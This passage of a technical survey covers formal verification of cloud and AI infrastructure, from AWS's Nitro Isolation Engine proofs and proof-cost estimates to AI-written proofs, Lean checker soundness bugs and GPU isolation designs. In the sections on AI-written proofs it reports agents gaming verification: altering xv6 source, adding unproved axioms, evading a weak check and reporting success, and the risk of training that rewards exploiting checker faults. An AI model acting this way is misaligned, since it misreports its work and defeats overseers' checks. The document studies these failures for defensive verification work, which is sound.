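Each function has a contract with a precondition and a postcondition, as in SPARK. One contract covers a virtual processor's request to switch itself on. The processor must already be on to make the request, so the contract requires the engine to return the error code "AlreadyOn" and leave everything else in the system unchanged, including other virtual machines.

The proof works backwards from each operation to the conditions under which it is safe. Suppose a function adds two 8-bit numbers, x and y. The addition overflows unless x + y ≤ 255, so this is its weakest precondition, the least restrictive condition that makes it safe. If the contract guarantees that neither number exceeds 100, the sum is at most 200 and the proof succeeds. Isabelle/HOL checks thousands of such obligations, most of them much larger. Together, these checks show that every verified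 function finishes, returns what its contract requires, and never makes a memory error.

#### Noninterference

A function can meet its contract and still leak data if the contract permits the leak. AWS therefore proved confidentiality separately, as a form of noninterference, which requires that secret data not affect what an observer can see.

Amazon Science gives the example of two machines, A and B, each with a public register and a private one. An observer can see only the public registers. Both public registers contain 0, so the observer cannot tell the machines apart, but A's private register contains 0 and B's contains 1. Both machines then run a program that puts 1 into the public register if the private register contains 1. A's public register still contains 0 but B's now contains 1, so the observer can work out what the private registers contained, even though the program never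 copied their contents.

To exclude such leaks, write s ≈ t when the observer cannot distinguish state s from state t. The engine must satisfy

s ≈ t ⇒ step(s) ≈ step(t)

for every operation. If no single step makes two such states distinguishable, no sequence of steps can, however long it is.

The same condition forces the engine to erase memory before reusing it. Suppose two states differ only in a page of memory left by a departed customer, which holds a model's weights in one state and zeros in the other. A new customer cannot tell the states apart before receiving the page. If the engine hands over the page without erasing it, the new customer can tell them apart by reading it, and the proof fails.

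Virtual machines have to communicate in practice, so AWS's theorem exempts a list of permitted flows. A mistake in that list would permit a leak that the proof does not rule out. A separate theorem covers integrity, stating that operations on one virtual machine leave the private state of every other unchanged. Rushby's second equation stated the same condition for red and black in 1981.

#### What the proof covers

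The proofs for AWS's Nitro Isolation Engine cover only part of it, though AWS calls Nitro the first formally verified hypervisor in a commercial cloud. In an abstract for a 2026 conference, Becker, Chong, Dockins and colleagues reported that the proofs so far covered the core calls for managing virtual machines, calls for switching virtual processors on and off, utility calls, and some of the code that handles faults, such as a virtual machine's access to an address that has no translation. Proofs for PCI device management and the virtual interrupt controller were still to come. Saidi, in *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine*, likewise limits the verified calls to those that start, run and shut down a virtual machine. Mulligan's announcement made the broader claim of functional correctness "for all operations".

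The missing PCI proof is the most important gap for AI. A GPU is usually a PCI device, and a hypervisor normally gives one to a virtual machine by mapping the GPU's registers into that machine and limiting the GPU's direct memory access. An error in either step could let one customer's GPU read another customer's memory, even if every verified call worked correctly.

This gap may not affect anyone yet, because AWS has announced the engine only for instances with its own Graviton5 processors, starting with a general-purpose type, and has not named any GPU instance that uses it. In December 2026 AWS launched its P7 series, which uses Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform (Buck, 2026, *NVIDIA and AWS Bring Vera Rubin to General Availability on Amazon EC2*). The larger P7 systems have Nvidia's Vera processors. *AWS re:Invent CEO Keynote* (Haranas, 2026) quotes AWS's chief executive on the "enhanced security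 through Nitro" of its GPU servers, but this refers to the Nitro system generally and does not imply that the verified engine runs on those servers.

#### What the proof assumes

Saidi lists the Rust compiler and the hardware among the proof's assumptions. The proof includes a model of the Graviton5 processor, and AWS tests whether parts of the formal specification agree with the real system. AWS used different tools to verify the engine's locks, which keep two processor cores from changing the same data at once. One was Verus, which was also used to verify Anvil's controllers and which Parno (2026) describes in *Developing provably correct Rust code with Verus*. Isabelle/HOL cannot check a Verus proof, so people presumably have to check that Verus proves the lock properties that the rest of the proof relies on.

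Noninterference covers only what the model's observer can see, so leaks through shared hardware need another remedy. AWS's *The EC2 approach to preventing side-channels* explains that customers never share a processor core's threads or its two fastest levels of cache. This rule prevents leaks through those components, but it is a design decision rather than a proven property of the engine.

The engine is also only one component of the Nitro system. *Overview of the AWS Nitro System* (Wilson, 2026) lists separate cards for storage and networking, and a security chip that protects the firmware. These components stay in the trusted base for the data they handle.

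AWS has published its general tools for reasoning about μRust and plans to let third parties inspect the engine's source code and proofs. An inspector could easily rerun the proof, since Isabelle/HOL checked the version with about 250,000 lines in half an hour on an ordinary laptop. Reading the specification would take much longer, and the inspector would also need evidence that AWS's servers run the inspected code.

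### The four projects compared

| | seL4 | CompCert | SeKVM | Nitro Isolation Engine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the proof establishes | C code matches its specification; later also confidentiality and integrity | machine code behaves as the C program allows | confidentiality and integrity of virtual machines | correct calls, confidentiality and integrity, for part of the engine |
| Lines of code | 8,700 | about 5,900 | about 3,800 | not in AWS's announcements |
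| Lines of specification and proof | about 200,000 | about 36,000 | tens of thousands | about 330,000 |
| Person-years | 20, including 9 for tools | 3, including writing the compiler | 2 | not in AWS's announcements |
| Proof assistant | Isabelle/HOL | Rocq | Rocq | Isabelle/HOL, with other tools for locks |
| Main assumptions | hardware, assembly code, start-up code; at first also the compiler | definitions of C and the processor, assembler, linker | hardware; no timing leaks | hardware, Rust compiler, list of permitted flows |

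The figures for seL4, CompCert and SeKVM come from the first publications, and seL4 and CompCert have grown since. Much of the Nitro total is specifications and the processor model, so the engine's size can't be inferred from it. At seL4's ratio of proof to code, 330,000 lines would correspond to about 14,000 lines of code, but this is little better than a guess.

### Estimating the cost of a larger proof

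seL4 needed about 23 lines of proof for each line of C, and 2.3 person-years per 1,000 lines of code. Without the reusable tools, the effort was 1.3 person-years per 1,000 lines. CompCert and SeKVM each took about half a person-year per 1,000 lines. Anvil's three Kubernetes controllers took only about 0.16, with six lines of proof for each line of code, but they are simpler programs and rely on a large amount of trusted code.

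If effort grows in proportion to the code, verifying a component of a million lines would take between 160 and 2,300 person-years at these rates. The rate for seL4, excluding the effort spent on its tools, gives about 1,260. A component of that size would be slightly larger than the 925,157 lines of Nvidia driver code that Jung and colleagues tested.

Effort may grow much faster than that. Matichuk and colleagues (2015), in *Empirical Study Towards a Leading Indicator for Cost of Formal Software Verification*, analysed 15,018 lemmas, the intermediate theorems of a proof, from seL4 and two other projects. The length p of a lemma's proof grew roughly with the square of the size s of its statement:

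p ≈ k · s²,

where k is a constant that depends on the project. A statement twice as large needed a proof about four times as long. The same research group had earlier found that effort is proportional to proof length.

If this rule also applied to whole components, and specifications grew in proportion to code, a component of a million lines, 115 times the size of seL4, would need a proof about 13,200 times as long, or 2.6 billion lines. Scaling up seL4's 11 person-years, which exclude work on tools, gives about 145,000 person-years. At an assumed $300,000 per person-year, that comes to about $44 billion, compared with about $380 million if effort grew only in proportion to code. A large chip maker could pay $380 million for a component that most of the industry uses, but nobody would pay $44 billion.

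The difference depends on how well the component divides into parts. If engineers can split a specification of size s into m equal parts and prove each one separately, the total becomes

m · k · (s/m)² = k · s²/m.

Verifying 115 parts of seL4's size would take 1,260 person-years, plus the work of proving that the parts fit together. A GPU driver may not divide cleanly into such parts, because many of its requests change the same page tables and queues while other requests are running.

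Even the range between the two estimates is only a rough guide. Matichuk and colleagues measured single lemmas, and counted the definitions that a statement depends on rather than lines of code. The developers of seL4, CompCert and the Nitro engine could choose designs that were easy to verify, but someone who inherits a million lines of driver code cannot. A proof of isolation alone, though, should take much less work because its specification is shorter. All of these rates come from people writing proofs by hand, and AI agents may lower them, as in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026), which concerns xv6, a small teaching operating system.

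### Faults in verified systems

Verified software has failed in practice, mostly outside the part that the proof covered. The best-known test involved CompCert, a verified C compiler. For *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Yang and colleagues built Csmith, which generates random C programs. Each program has only one correct result, so if it gives different results when compiled with two compilers, at least one compiler is wrong. Over three years, Csmith found more than 325 previously unknown bugs in widely used compilers.

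It found a few bugs in CompCert as well, but none in the verified translation. Some were in the part that reads and simplifies the source text, which had no proof at the time. Others came from the description of the PowerPC processor. One of its instructions has a 16-bit field for a distance in memory, which can represent numbers from −32,768 to 32,767. The description omitted this limit, so CompCert could produce an instruction with the number −44,432 that was correct according to the description. The assembler rejected the instruction, so nobody got a program that silently did the wrong thing. After CompCert's developers fixed these problems, Yang and colleagues spent about six years of processor time looking for a program that CompCert compiled wrongly, and found none.

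Fonseca and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined three systems whose developers had proved that several computers would keep consistent data. In more than eight months of reading code and testing, they found 16 bugs:

- Eleven were in the unverified code that connects the verified part to the network, the disk and the operating system. Chapar, one of the three systems, assumed that the network never delivers a message twice. Real networks sometimes do, and a duplicate could break the consistency that the theorem guaranteed.
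- Three were in specifications, which permitted behaviour that users would consider wrong.
- Two were in the verification tools, where a fault could make the tool accept an incorrect program.

Fonseca and colleagues looked for mistakes in the verified protocols themselves and found none, so the proofs had removed the kind of fault that is hardest to find by testing. Most of the 16 bugs they did find were in a small amount of code, and a testing tool they built for that code could detect 13 of the 16.

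Hardware can break a proof's assumptions too. In January 2018 researchers disclosed Meltdown, a flaw that let ordinary programs on many Intel processors read memory reserved for the operating system. Because this could happen without any error in seL4's C code, its developers had to add a defence to the version for those processors.

### What a proof adds to the trusted base

Once a component has been proved correct, users have to trust the specification, the proof checker, the compiler and the hardware model instead of trusting its code directly.

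The specification can be large, and a mistake in it could pass through the proof unnoticed. seL4's abstract specification had 4,900 lines, more than half as many as the C code. Both the seL4 and Nitro teams reduced this risk by proving that the specification itself preserves confidentiality and integrity. A reader who cares only about isolation can then concentrate on a shorter definition of what an observer can see and which information flows are permitted. Connecting code caused most of the bugs in Fonseca's study. For that code, developers have to write down what the proof assumes about the network, the disk or the device, and test those assumptions.

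The checker is usually the easiest of the four to trust. In Isabelle/HOL, only a small part of the program can create a theorem, so a bug elsewhere may make a proof fail but cannot make a false statement pass. Tools such as Verus, which depend on automatic solvers, save their users work but require them to trust a much larger program. Many projects share each checker, so a fault in a checker could affect several projects' proofs, but heavy use also makes the fault more likely to be found.

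How much a proof must trust the compiler depends on the language. A C programmer can use CompCert, a verified compiler, or compare the machine code with the source as Sewell and colleagues did. The Nitro engine relies on the ordinary Rust compiler, which is unverified and far larger than the engine. Proofs about GPU kernels similarly rely on Nvidia's unverified assembler.

Only the chip's maker can check the hardware model against the design, as with Nvidia's GPUs. AWS designs Graviton5, so it could in principle make that check for its own engine.

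## Proofs written and defects found by AI systems

In 2026 two researchers used AI agents to verify a small but complete operating-system kernel in 102 days, at a far lower cost per line than the hand-written proofs above. Models have also become good at finding flaws, including in the programs that check proofs.

### How a model and a checker work together

"Vericoding" means having a model write a program together with a proof that it meets a formal specification. Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A benchmark for vericoding*, collected 12,504 specifications for such tasks. One task is to add two binary numbers, a and b, each stored as a list of digits. The specification requires that the result consist only of zeros and ones and that

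value(result) = value(a) + value(b).

The model receives the specification with gaps where the program and the proof belong, and the loop runs as follows:

1. The model fills the gaps.
2. A script looks for known ways of cheating, such as a command that makes the checker assume the theorem.
3. The checker examines the proof.
4. If the script or the checker rejects the answer, the model gets the error messages and tries again. Most tasks allowed five attempts.

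A wrong attempt only wastes computing time, so nobody has to trust the model or read its proof. In The Cognitive Revolution's *The Great Security Update*, Byron Cook, who leads work on formal methods at AWS, describes the same division of labour, in which generative AI searches for a proof and a checker that follows a few fixed rules decides whether it is valid. LARK, Zhang and colleagues' tool for verifying GPU kernels, also sends a faulty kernel back to the model that wrote it, with an explanation of the fault.

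An agent that can edit files needs closer supervision, because it could change the theorem instead of proving it. *ProsaBuddy* (2026), whose agents write proofs about real-time scheduling, therefore does not treat successful compilation alone as evidence of a proof. An auditing script also looks for forbidden commands in the proof and checks that the agent has changed nothing outside it, except to import trusted libraries. Accepting a proof requires trusting this script as well as Rocq, but not the tools the agent used to find the proof.

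### Benchmark results

Bursuc and colleagues tested nine models in three languages. Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, and Verus rely on automatic solvers, while Lean requires more explicit proofs. Counting a task as solved if at least one model solved it, the models solved 82% of the tasks in Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean. No single model matched these combined rates.

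The *AlgoVeri* benchmark (2026) uses the same 77 classical algorithms in all three languages, while the *Vero* benchmark (2026) uses whole software repositories.

| Benchmark | Date | Model | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vericoding | September 2025 | the best one for each language | Dafny 67.5%, Verus 30.9%, Lean 17.9% |
| AlgoVeri | February 2026 | Gemini 3 Flash | Dafny 40.3%, Verus 24.7%, Lean 7.8% |
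| Vero | August 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 87.3% of specifications when writing code and proof, 85.8% when writing only the proof |

The tasks differ from row to row, so the rows do not show a trend. A better measure of progress is the success rate on an older set of 782 Dafny programs that lack only their proofs. The best model's rate rose from 68% in June 2024 to 89% in 2025.

Vero's figures are shares of specifications, and a repository is fully verified only when all its specifications hold. The specifications left unproved were mostly the hardest, where the agent had to discover facts that many functions rely on. Agents that got stuck kept adding to the proof and rarely revised the program to make it easier to verify.

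Benchmarks also omit much of what makes system software hard to verify. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) notes that existing Rocq benchmarks contain almost no concurrency or shared memory, both of which GPU drivers use heavily.

Proofs are still getting cheaper. *RAIN* (2026) describes an agent specialised in Rocq that succeeded about as often as general programming agents on a sample of theorems, but cost 17% less than one of them and 49% less than another.

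### A complete operating-system kernel

In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, M. Frans Kaashoek and Nickolai Zeldovich of MIT verified xv6, a teaching operating system with 6,657 lines of C and assembly code. xv6 is harder to verify than its size suggests because it has a file system, runs on several processor cores and lets its disk use direct memory access, none of which seL4's first proof covered.

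The proof covers the compiled machine code, so the compiler is outside the trusted computing base. The main theorem specifies what may appear on the console. For example, if a user types "echo hello world", the system may print only "hello world" or one of a list of error messages. The theorem can hold only if the page tables, interrupts, disk driver and everything else involved work correctly.

The theorem does not rule out leaks from one process to another, so it does not establish the confidentiality that the seL4 and Nitro proofs address. It also does not guarantee that the system ever prints anything.

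| Measure | Amount |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time, including building the proof framework | 102 days |
| Lines of Rocq | 1.6 million, of which agents wrote 1.27 million and other tools generated the rest |
| Prompts from the two researchers | 6,058, typically about 13 words long |
| Running time of the agents, added together | 2,153 hours |
| Claude subscriptions | less than $3,000, not counting rented servers |

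Two people working full time for 102 days is 0.56 person-years of work, or about 0.08 person-years per 1,000 lines of code. seL4 took 2.3 person-years per 1,000 lines, about 27 times as much. Some of the difference is because the two people are experts in verified systems and know xv6 well. At the $300,000 per person-year assumed earlier, their time was worth about $170,000, which was still nearly all of the cost.

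At the same rate, a million lines would take about 84 person-years if effort grew in proportion to size, but about 12,600 if it grew with the square of size. AI agents lower both estimates but don't settle which is more accurate. Checking the proofs could also become slow. The xv6 proofs take 81 minutes to check on a 24-core machine, and even if checking time grew only in proportion to size, a million lines would take more than eight days. Checking became about five times faster after an agent translated the proofs into Lean.

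Kaashoek and Zeldovich found that agents were good at proving a clearly specified function correct but poor at choosing abstractions. The agents described the file system by the contents of its disk blocks, which made the specifications so long that the work stalled. The researchers had to make the agents describe it as files and directories instead. The researchers also had to work out much of the plan for concurrency, such as which part of the proof "owns" a piece of shared memory at each moment. Three parts of the project took three attempts each because the researchers had not fully understood what they were asking for.

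### Weak specifications

Bursuc and colleagues inspected a sample of successful solutions and found that roughly 9% had specifications too weak to rule out incorrect programs. For instance, if a specification for adding binary numbers required only that the result consist of zeros and ones, a program that always returned 0 would satisfy it. Another 15% of the solutions had specifications that were poorly translated from another language.

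Comparing a model's specification with a reference does not guarantee that the specification is correct, since the reference may be wrong too. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (2026) audited a Lean benchmark and found flaws in 81 of its 161 entries. In three cases, a model's specification contained the same mistake as the reference, so the proof that they were equivalent succeeded. Two other equivalence proofs were vacuous because, for some input, no program could have satisfied either specification.

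*The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) describes problems with security software that agents wrote and verified in SPARK, the language Nvidia uses for some of its firmware. An encoder for post-quantum cryptography was correct for only one set of parameters. A routine for deriving keys put values in the wrong order and still passed every proof. In both cases the proofs were valid, but nobody had specified the property that failed. In another case, an agent got round a weak check and reported success.

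The xv6 agents also took shortcuts. When a bug in xv6 kept one agent from proving a function that allocates files, the agent changed xv6's source code to make the proof work. On another attempt it added an axiom, a statement that Rocq accepts without proof. The researchers noticed the source change because the agent had no permission to alter the official source, and they found the axiom in an automatically generated list.

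In a more worrying case, a theorem meant to show that files survive a power failure assumed that every restart began with a fresh copy of the original disk, so it proved nothing about recovery. An agent had recorded this in a long design document that the researchers had not read in full. They learned of it when they asked whether all the projects were finished.

One way to limit such mistakes is to prove a theorem about the whole system. Rocq would reject the proof of the main xv6 theorem if the specifications of two internal functions did not fit together, so the researchers could review those specifications less carefully. They still had to state the main theorem correctly, and it depends on about 4,600 lines of their own definitions, as well as on the model of the processor.

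### Hardware models and proof upkeep

The processor model came from RISC-V International's official machine-readable description of the RISC-V instruction set. In Rocq, the model has about 60,000 lines, about nine times as many as xv6, and the main theorem depends on about 21,000 of them. The model contained a bug that let one core restore a page-table entry that another core had just removed. On a real processor, that could let a program keep using memory that the system had reassigned.

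Kaashoek and Zeldovich wrote the models of memory and devices themselves, then compared the whole model with an emulator, a real circuit board and a simulated processor. The 77 tests revealed 35 differences. Many were harmless, but the disk model carried out requests strictly in order and the emulator's disk did not, so Kaashoek and Zeldovich had to change both the model and the proof. Retrying against a proof checker would not have exposed that mistake, because the checker only tests whether a proof holds for the model.

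Agents seem to make proofs much easier to maintain. The researchers updated the proof 26 times for new versions of xv6, and any change to the source could alter addresses throughout the machine code. A typical update took 35 minutes of agent time and two prompts. The longest took 12.2 hours because the change also affected a specification. But these changes were small, and a program such as Linux or an Nvidia driver changes far more between releases. The slowest part of the project was strengthening a specification that many proofs relied on.

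### Faults in the proof checkers

A soundness fault is a flaw that lets a proof checker accept a proof of a false statement. People writing ordinary proofs are unlikely to trigger one by accident, but training that rewards a model whenever the checker accepts its proof also rewards exploiting such a fault. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) recommends using the strictest available checks in such training.

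On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a supposed disproof of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about whole numbers, produced with AI assistance. It contained no obvious gaps, and according to Openwall (2026), both Lean and an independent checker called nanoda accepted it. Three days later Kiran Gopinathan traced the supposed disproof to a fault in Lean's checking core, the small part of the program that checks whether a proof is valid. Lean's developers released a fix within an hour of his report, according to the account quoted by skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*.

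It was one of several such faults that summer. Lean's release notes (2026) record one that Patrick Hulin found with GPT-5.6 Sol. In August, Lean's developers fixed three more that Daniel Selsam of OpenAI found with the company's internal models. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes another, which the company found while using GPT-5.6 to review code.

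| Published in 2026 | Location of the fault | Other safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| 22 July | checking core | comparator, the recommended tool for checking untrusted proofs, was unaffected |
| 28 July | checking core | comparator did not stop it; nanoda lacked this fault but had another that the same proof could exploit |
| 21 August | checking core | nanoda rejected the false proofs |
| 21 August | checking core | nanoda accepted the false proof |
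| 21 August | Lean's runtime | checkers that do not use this runtime were unaffected |
| 9 September | a function for handling text, outside the core | not reported |

Lean's developers have repaired all six defects. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, said of such defects, "This is going to keep happening," according to Openwall.

A second checker helps, and Lean's developers encourage people to write independent ones because disagreements between checkers expose faults. But the results with nanoda show that two checkers can fail together. Multiplying their separate probabilities of failure would therefore underestimate the risk that both fail, as it would for a container inside a virtual machine.

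*Funding Formal Methods for the Cyberpocalypse* reports that a model specialised in security found confirmed soundness faults in Rocq, Verus and two other verification tools, and none in a fifth. The proofs of CompCert, SeKVM and xv6 rely on Rocq, and Anvil's rely on Verus. A fault affects a proof only if the proof depends on it. Anyone with the proof files can rerun them on the repaired checker, which takes much less work than writing new proofs.

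Trust in Lean depends on more than its checking core. Lean's native_decide command runs compiled code and accepts the answer as proved, which adds the entire compiler to the trusted base. Compiler bugs have led to proofs of false statements this way. *who watches the watchers* describes a buffer overflow in the runtime that Lean programs depend on. Proofs about such a program would not rule out an attack through this flaw.

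### Whether finding and fixing flaws is enough

Kathleen Fisher, who was directing RAND's cybersecurity work when she and Cook gave their interview, said that AI already helps attackers at every level of skill. She compared today's software to a house with its doors and windows open. She wants to close and lock them, but considers total security neither necessary nor realistic. She and Cook expect AI and formal methods together to make software safer. Cook hopes developers will turn each security incident into a written property and check all later code against it.

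*Funding Formal Methods for the Cyberpocalypse* makes a stronger case for urgency, arguing that attack is easier than defence and that many organisations are slow to install fixes, for example because regulators must approve updates to medical devices. But it also cites the cryptographer Matthew Green, who believes that AI will help defenders much more than attackers.

The record in Lean and xv6 offers some support for relying on repair. The xv6 proof revealed ten bugs in the operating-system kernel, and the researchers fixed them all. Most caused crashes, missed events or inconsistent data, but one could make a processor run leftover instructions from an earlier program. AI can also help fix bugs. *OSFoundry* (2026) describes agents that built a working operating system from written specifications, using tests and reviews instead of proofs. On 11 bug-fixing tasks in Linux, the agents were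 1.8 times as accurate as OpenAI's Codex, although 11 tasks are too few to generalize to Linux as a whole.

*Funding Formal Methods for the Cyberpocalypse* relays a third-hand report that groups selling vulnerabilities often find the same flaw within a day or two of each other because they use the same models. If so, a developer who searches with those models before a release may remove most of what attackers would find. However, many attackers could also have a flaw before users have installed the fix.

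Repair therefore works best when a supplier can update every copy quickly. It works much better for software on an operator's own servers than for management controllers, whose fixes have to pass through each server maker. Repeated searching also cannot show that no flaws remain. Lean's checking core is small and its developers know that every proof depends on it, yet people using AI found or exploited four faults in it within about a month. A proof has a clear end point, and trying to complete one is also a way to find flaws. One xv6 bug had escaped notice because people had tested the system only on an emulator whose default settings hid it.

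Some people doubt that proofs will spread to existing software even if they become easy to produce. The same essay warns against simply paying for verified replacements of popular programs, because much of what those programs are supposed to do is recorded only in old emails and bug reports. Galois' *Formal Verification Has Become Essential* predicts that AI will make proofs abundant but notes that proofs from different tools rarely fit together. For example, researchers have written dozens of incompatible formal definitions of C. Galois sells verification work, so it stands to gain from the investment it calls for, but the Nitro engine, which mixes Isabelle/HOL and Verus proofs, also has the problem of fitting them together.

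In a reply to the essay, Adam Chlipala, an academic who specializes in verification, argued that recovering old specifications will matter less in the long run. He expects AI to redesign whole systems, which would need specifications only for their overall purpose. Another commenter pointed out that a sandbox, which confines programs, can be specified in one sentence: no program inside it can write to a file outside it. Proving this would still require a model of the machine, and the commenter wrote that nobody had released a complete machine-readable model of any hardware in production use.

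## Designs that remove a layer instead of verifying it

Engineers can remove a large component from the trusted computing base for a security property without proving that component correct. They add a small component that blocks every action by the large one that would violate the property, so the property holds however badly the large component fails. Rushby's censor restricted the software that handled users' secrets in this way, and AWS's Nitro Isolation Engine does the same to the older hypervisor.

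This works only if every action that could affect the property passes through the small component, the component's rule permits nothing harmful, and the component applies the rule correctly. The large component can still stop the service, but that breaks none of the three properties.

### Confining the GPU driver

The simplest design puts the GPU and its driver in their own virtual machine. An attacker who exploits a memory error in the driver then controls that virtual machine instead of the whole host. The hypervisor, the IOMMU, the GPU's firmware and the chips stay in the trusted computing base.

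The driver also stays in the trusted computing base for any data on the GPU, because it still writes the GPU's page tables and could map one customer's memory into another customer's program. Confinement alone protects the host from the driver but does not protect customers who share the GPU.

*Honeycomb* (Mai, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) closed this gap for one AMD GPU by placing a security monitor, a small hypervisor, underneath the driver's copy of Linux. The monitor intercepts all traffic between the driver and the GPU, including changes to the GPU's page tables, and records which application owns each page of GPU memory. If the driver tries to map a private page into a second application, the monitor blocks the mapping. Because the monitor enforces isolation while the system runs, isolation doesn't require a proof about the driver.

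The monitor also has to recognise a correct start-up sequence. The researchers found no public specification of one, so they recorded a normal start-up and studied the driver's source code to work out which steps to allow. Rules inferred this way could still permit something unsafe. While studying the start-up process, they also found five bugs in AMD's driver. Two set up hardware queues with wrong values, two switched queues on too early, and one accessed memory outside a buffer. The driver's developers confirmed and fixed all five.

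### Confining the inference code

*VECODI* (Kiri, De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues, 2026) confines inference code on a microcontroller, a small single-chip computer of the kind found in sensors. Many Arm microcontrollers have a Secure World, which holds keys and handles start-up checks, and a Normal World for everything else. Some earlier designs protected a model by running the inference code in the Secure World, where a flaw in a large numerical library could expose the device's keys.

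VECODI keeps the inference code in the Normal World and adds a few functions to the Secure World that control access to its memory. A run has four steps:

1. The Secure World compares the code's hash with a registered value, closes the code's memory to other software and decrypts the private part of the model into it.
2. It checks that the request has an authorised user's signature and that the user has not used up a fixed number of runs. This limit makes it harder to copy a model by questioning it many times.
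3. It turns off interrupts and runs the inference code from start to finish, so that no other software can run in the meantime and read the model.
4. It erases temporary data, closes the memory again and signs a statement that identifies the code, the model, the settings and the output.

This reduced the code in the Secure World from 34,865 lines to 1,523 and added 0.83 milliseconds to a run of about 1.16 seconds. Signing the statement took another 230 milliseconds, but any design with signed results would have a similar delay.

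The reduction applies to the safety of the Secure World. The inference code still handles the decrypted weights, so a flaw in it could leak them, and an arithmetic mistake would produce a wrong answer with a valid signature. Nearly all of the 34,865 lines therefore remain in the trusted base for confidentiality of the weights and correct computation. Kiri and colleagues rely on the model's provider to get this code right. They also assume that the Secure World has no flaws, the device starts securely and a controller restricts direct memory access.

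The design would not transfer easily to an AI server. It assumes a chip with a single processor core that can stop all other work during a run, whereas a server has dozens of cores and handles many requests at once.

### Checking GPU programs before they run

Honeycomb adds a second safeguard, a validator that examines each GPU kernel when a program loads it. The page records keep customers out of each other's private memory, but each customer's GPU address space also contains system areas, such as program code and buffers for exchanging data. A GPU kernel that could write to these areas could change its own code after passing the check. The validator must therefore establish that the GPU kernel writes only to the customer's private area.

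It does this by working out the range of every address that the GPU kernel could use. Take a GPU kernel that fills an array, using 128 groups of 256 threads, each of which writes one four-byte number. Thread t of group g writes to

address = start + 4 · (256g + t), where 0 ≤ g ≤ 127 and 0 ≤ t ≤ 255.

The highest address is start + 131,068, so the last write ends 131,072 bytes after the start of the array. If the array begins at least that far below the top of the private area, no thread can write past the top. The developer supplies this requirement as a precondition, and the validator relies on it. Another monitor, in the customer's own virtual machine, checks it against the real arguments at every launch.

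The method fails when an address depends on data in memory, for example when a program looks up a position in one array and uses it to write to another. The developer then has to add a check that runs on the GPU. The language model BERT needed no such checks, because most of its GPU code is matrix multiplication with regular access patterns. A program that trains a version of GPT-2 needed 44 because of its sorting routines.

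Mai and colleagues deliberately kept the validator simple, at 12,299 lines. An automatic solver could have handled more cases, but it would have added far more code to the trusted base. Z3, a popular solver, has about 525,000 lines. The validator reads machine code, so the trusted base also excludes the compiler and assembler, which LARK's proofs assume are correct.

| Component | Lines in the base with Honeycomb | Lines in the base with ordinary Linux |
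|---|---|---|
| Linux and the privileged AMD driver | outside the base | about 1.5 million |
| AMD's libraries | outside the base | about 397,000 |
| Validator, monitors and Rust's runtime | 82,738 | not needed |

About 51,000 of Honeycomb's lines of code belong to the Rust runtime. The researchers designed the validator to accept only safe memory accesses but did not give a machine-checked proof that it does.

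In tests of 23 applications, run times ranged from 0.89 to 1.27 times those on ordinary Linux. BERT ran 2% slower, and training GPT-2 took no longer. Validating all 73 GPU kernels for one training program took 162 milliseconds and only had to be done once. The recurring overhead comes from other parts of the design. Encryption cut the speed of copying between main memory and the GPU from 10.6 to 2.2 GB per second, and launching an empty GPU kernel took 25 microseconds instead of 13. Programs that copy a lot of data or launch many tiny GPU kernels therefore slow down the most. Both language models had fewer than 130 million parameters and ran on one consumer GPU, so the results provide little evidence about a large model spread over several GPUs.

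Honeycomb's guarantee has several conditions:

- The processor must support confidential virtual machines, and that support must work.
- The connection to the GPU needs protection against tampering. Special hardware can provide it. Otherwise, the operator needs tamper detection and a controlled start-up, which puts the boot firmware back in the base.
- The GPU must check its firmware correctly, and nobody may be able to read or alter the GPU's memory physically.
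- Attackers must not use leaks through timing or power consumption, which the design leaves to other defences.

The prototype did not fully meet the first condition. The researchers had trouble connecting the GPU to a confidential virtual machine, so the driver's virtual machine ran without that protection. A hostile host could in principle have interfered with the monitor inside it.

The validator also does not check what a GPU kernel computes. The faulty CUTLASS example that left part of a matrix product uncomputed would probably have passed, since skipping work does not cause writes outside any area.

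### Checking results by repeating the computation

Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes an inspection system that, like TAO, checks a machine's work by repeating it on another machine. The system is meant for a treaty in which rival states limit their use of AI. Inspectors would need to confirm what a data centre's computers did without learning the operator's secrets.

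Devices on the network cables would hash all traffic in and out of the AI servers and send only the hashes to the inspectors. The inspectors would later choose some hashes at random, and the operator would supply the matching data to isolated computers inside the data centre, which would rerun the requests.

Repeating a large model's computation takes GPUs, which could bring the whole GPU stack back into the trusted base. Cankaya avoids this by splitting the job between two machines. A minimal trusted device, the instructor, sends only the inputs to an untrusted machine with GPUs, the executor. The instructor withholds the operator's claimed output because malicious software on the executor could otherwise return it without computing anything. It then compares the executor's result with the claimed output. The instructor only has to manage data and compare bits, so it could be small enough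 for formal verification.

Two matching results can both be wrong if, for example, the original server and the executor use the same version of cuBLAS and repeat the same mistake. Cankaya recommends at least three sets of computers with different suppliers and software, which must agree before any verdict leaves the isolated room. Different hardware also rounds differently, so the operator would have to record batch sizes, software versions and other details the checkers need to reproduce the original arithmetic.

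#### What sampling can miss

Repeating every request would be expensive, so Cankaya's inspectors check a random sample. If a fraction p of all requests is faulty and they check n requests, the probability of finding at least one fault is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

| Requests checked | 1 in 100 faulty | 1 in 1,000 faulty | 1 in 1,000,000 faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 95% | 26% | 0.03% |
| 3,000 | almost 100% | 95% | 0.3% |
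| 10,000 | almost 100% | almost 100% | 1% |

The number of checks required does not depend on how many requests the data centre handles, which makes sampling attractive for large facilities. But the table also shows that sampling is nearly useless against rare faults. An attacker who altered one customer's answers would almost certainly escape notice. This weakness matters less under a treaty, because a state would have to cheat many times to gain much, and being caught once could have serious consequences.

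The formula assumes that a check always detects a fault. If it detects only half of them, p/2 replaces p, and the chance that 3,000 checks find a one-in-1,000 fault falls from 95% to about 78%. Sampling also detects faults only after the answers have gone out.

#### Checks on every result

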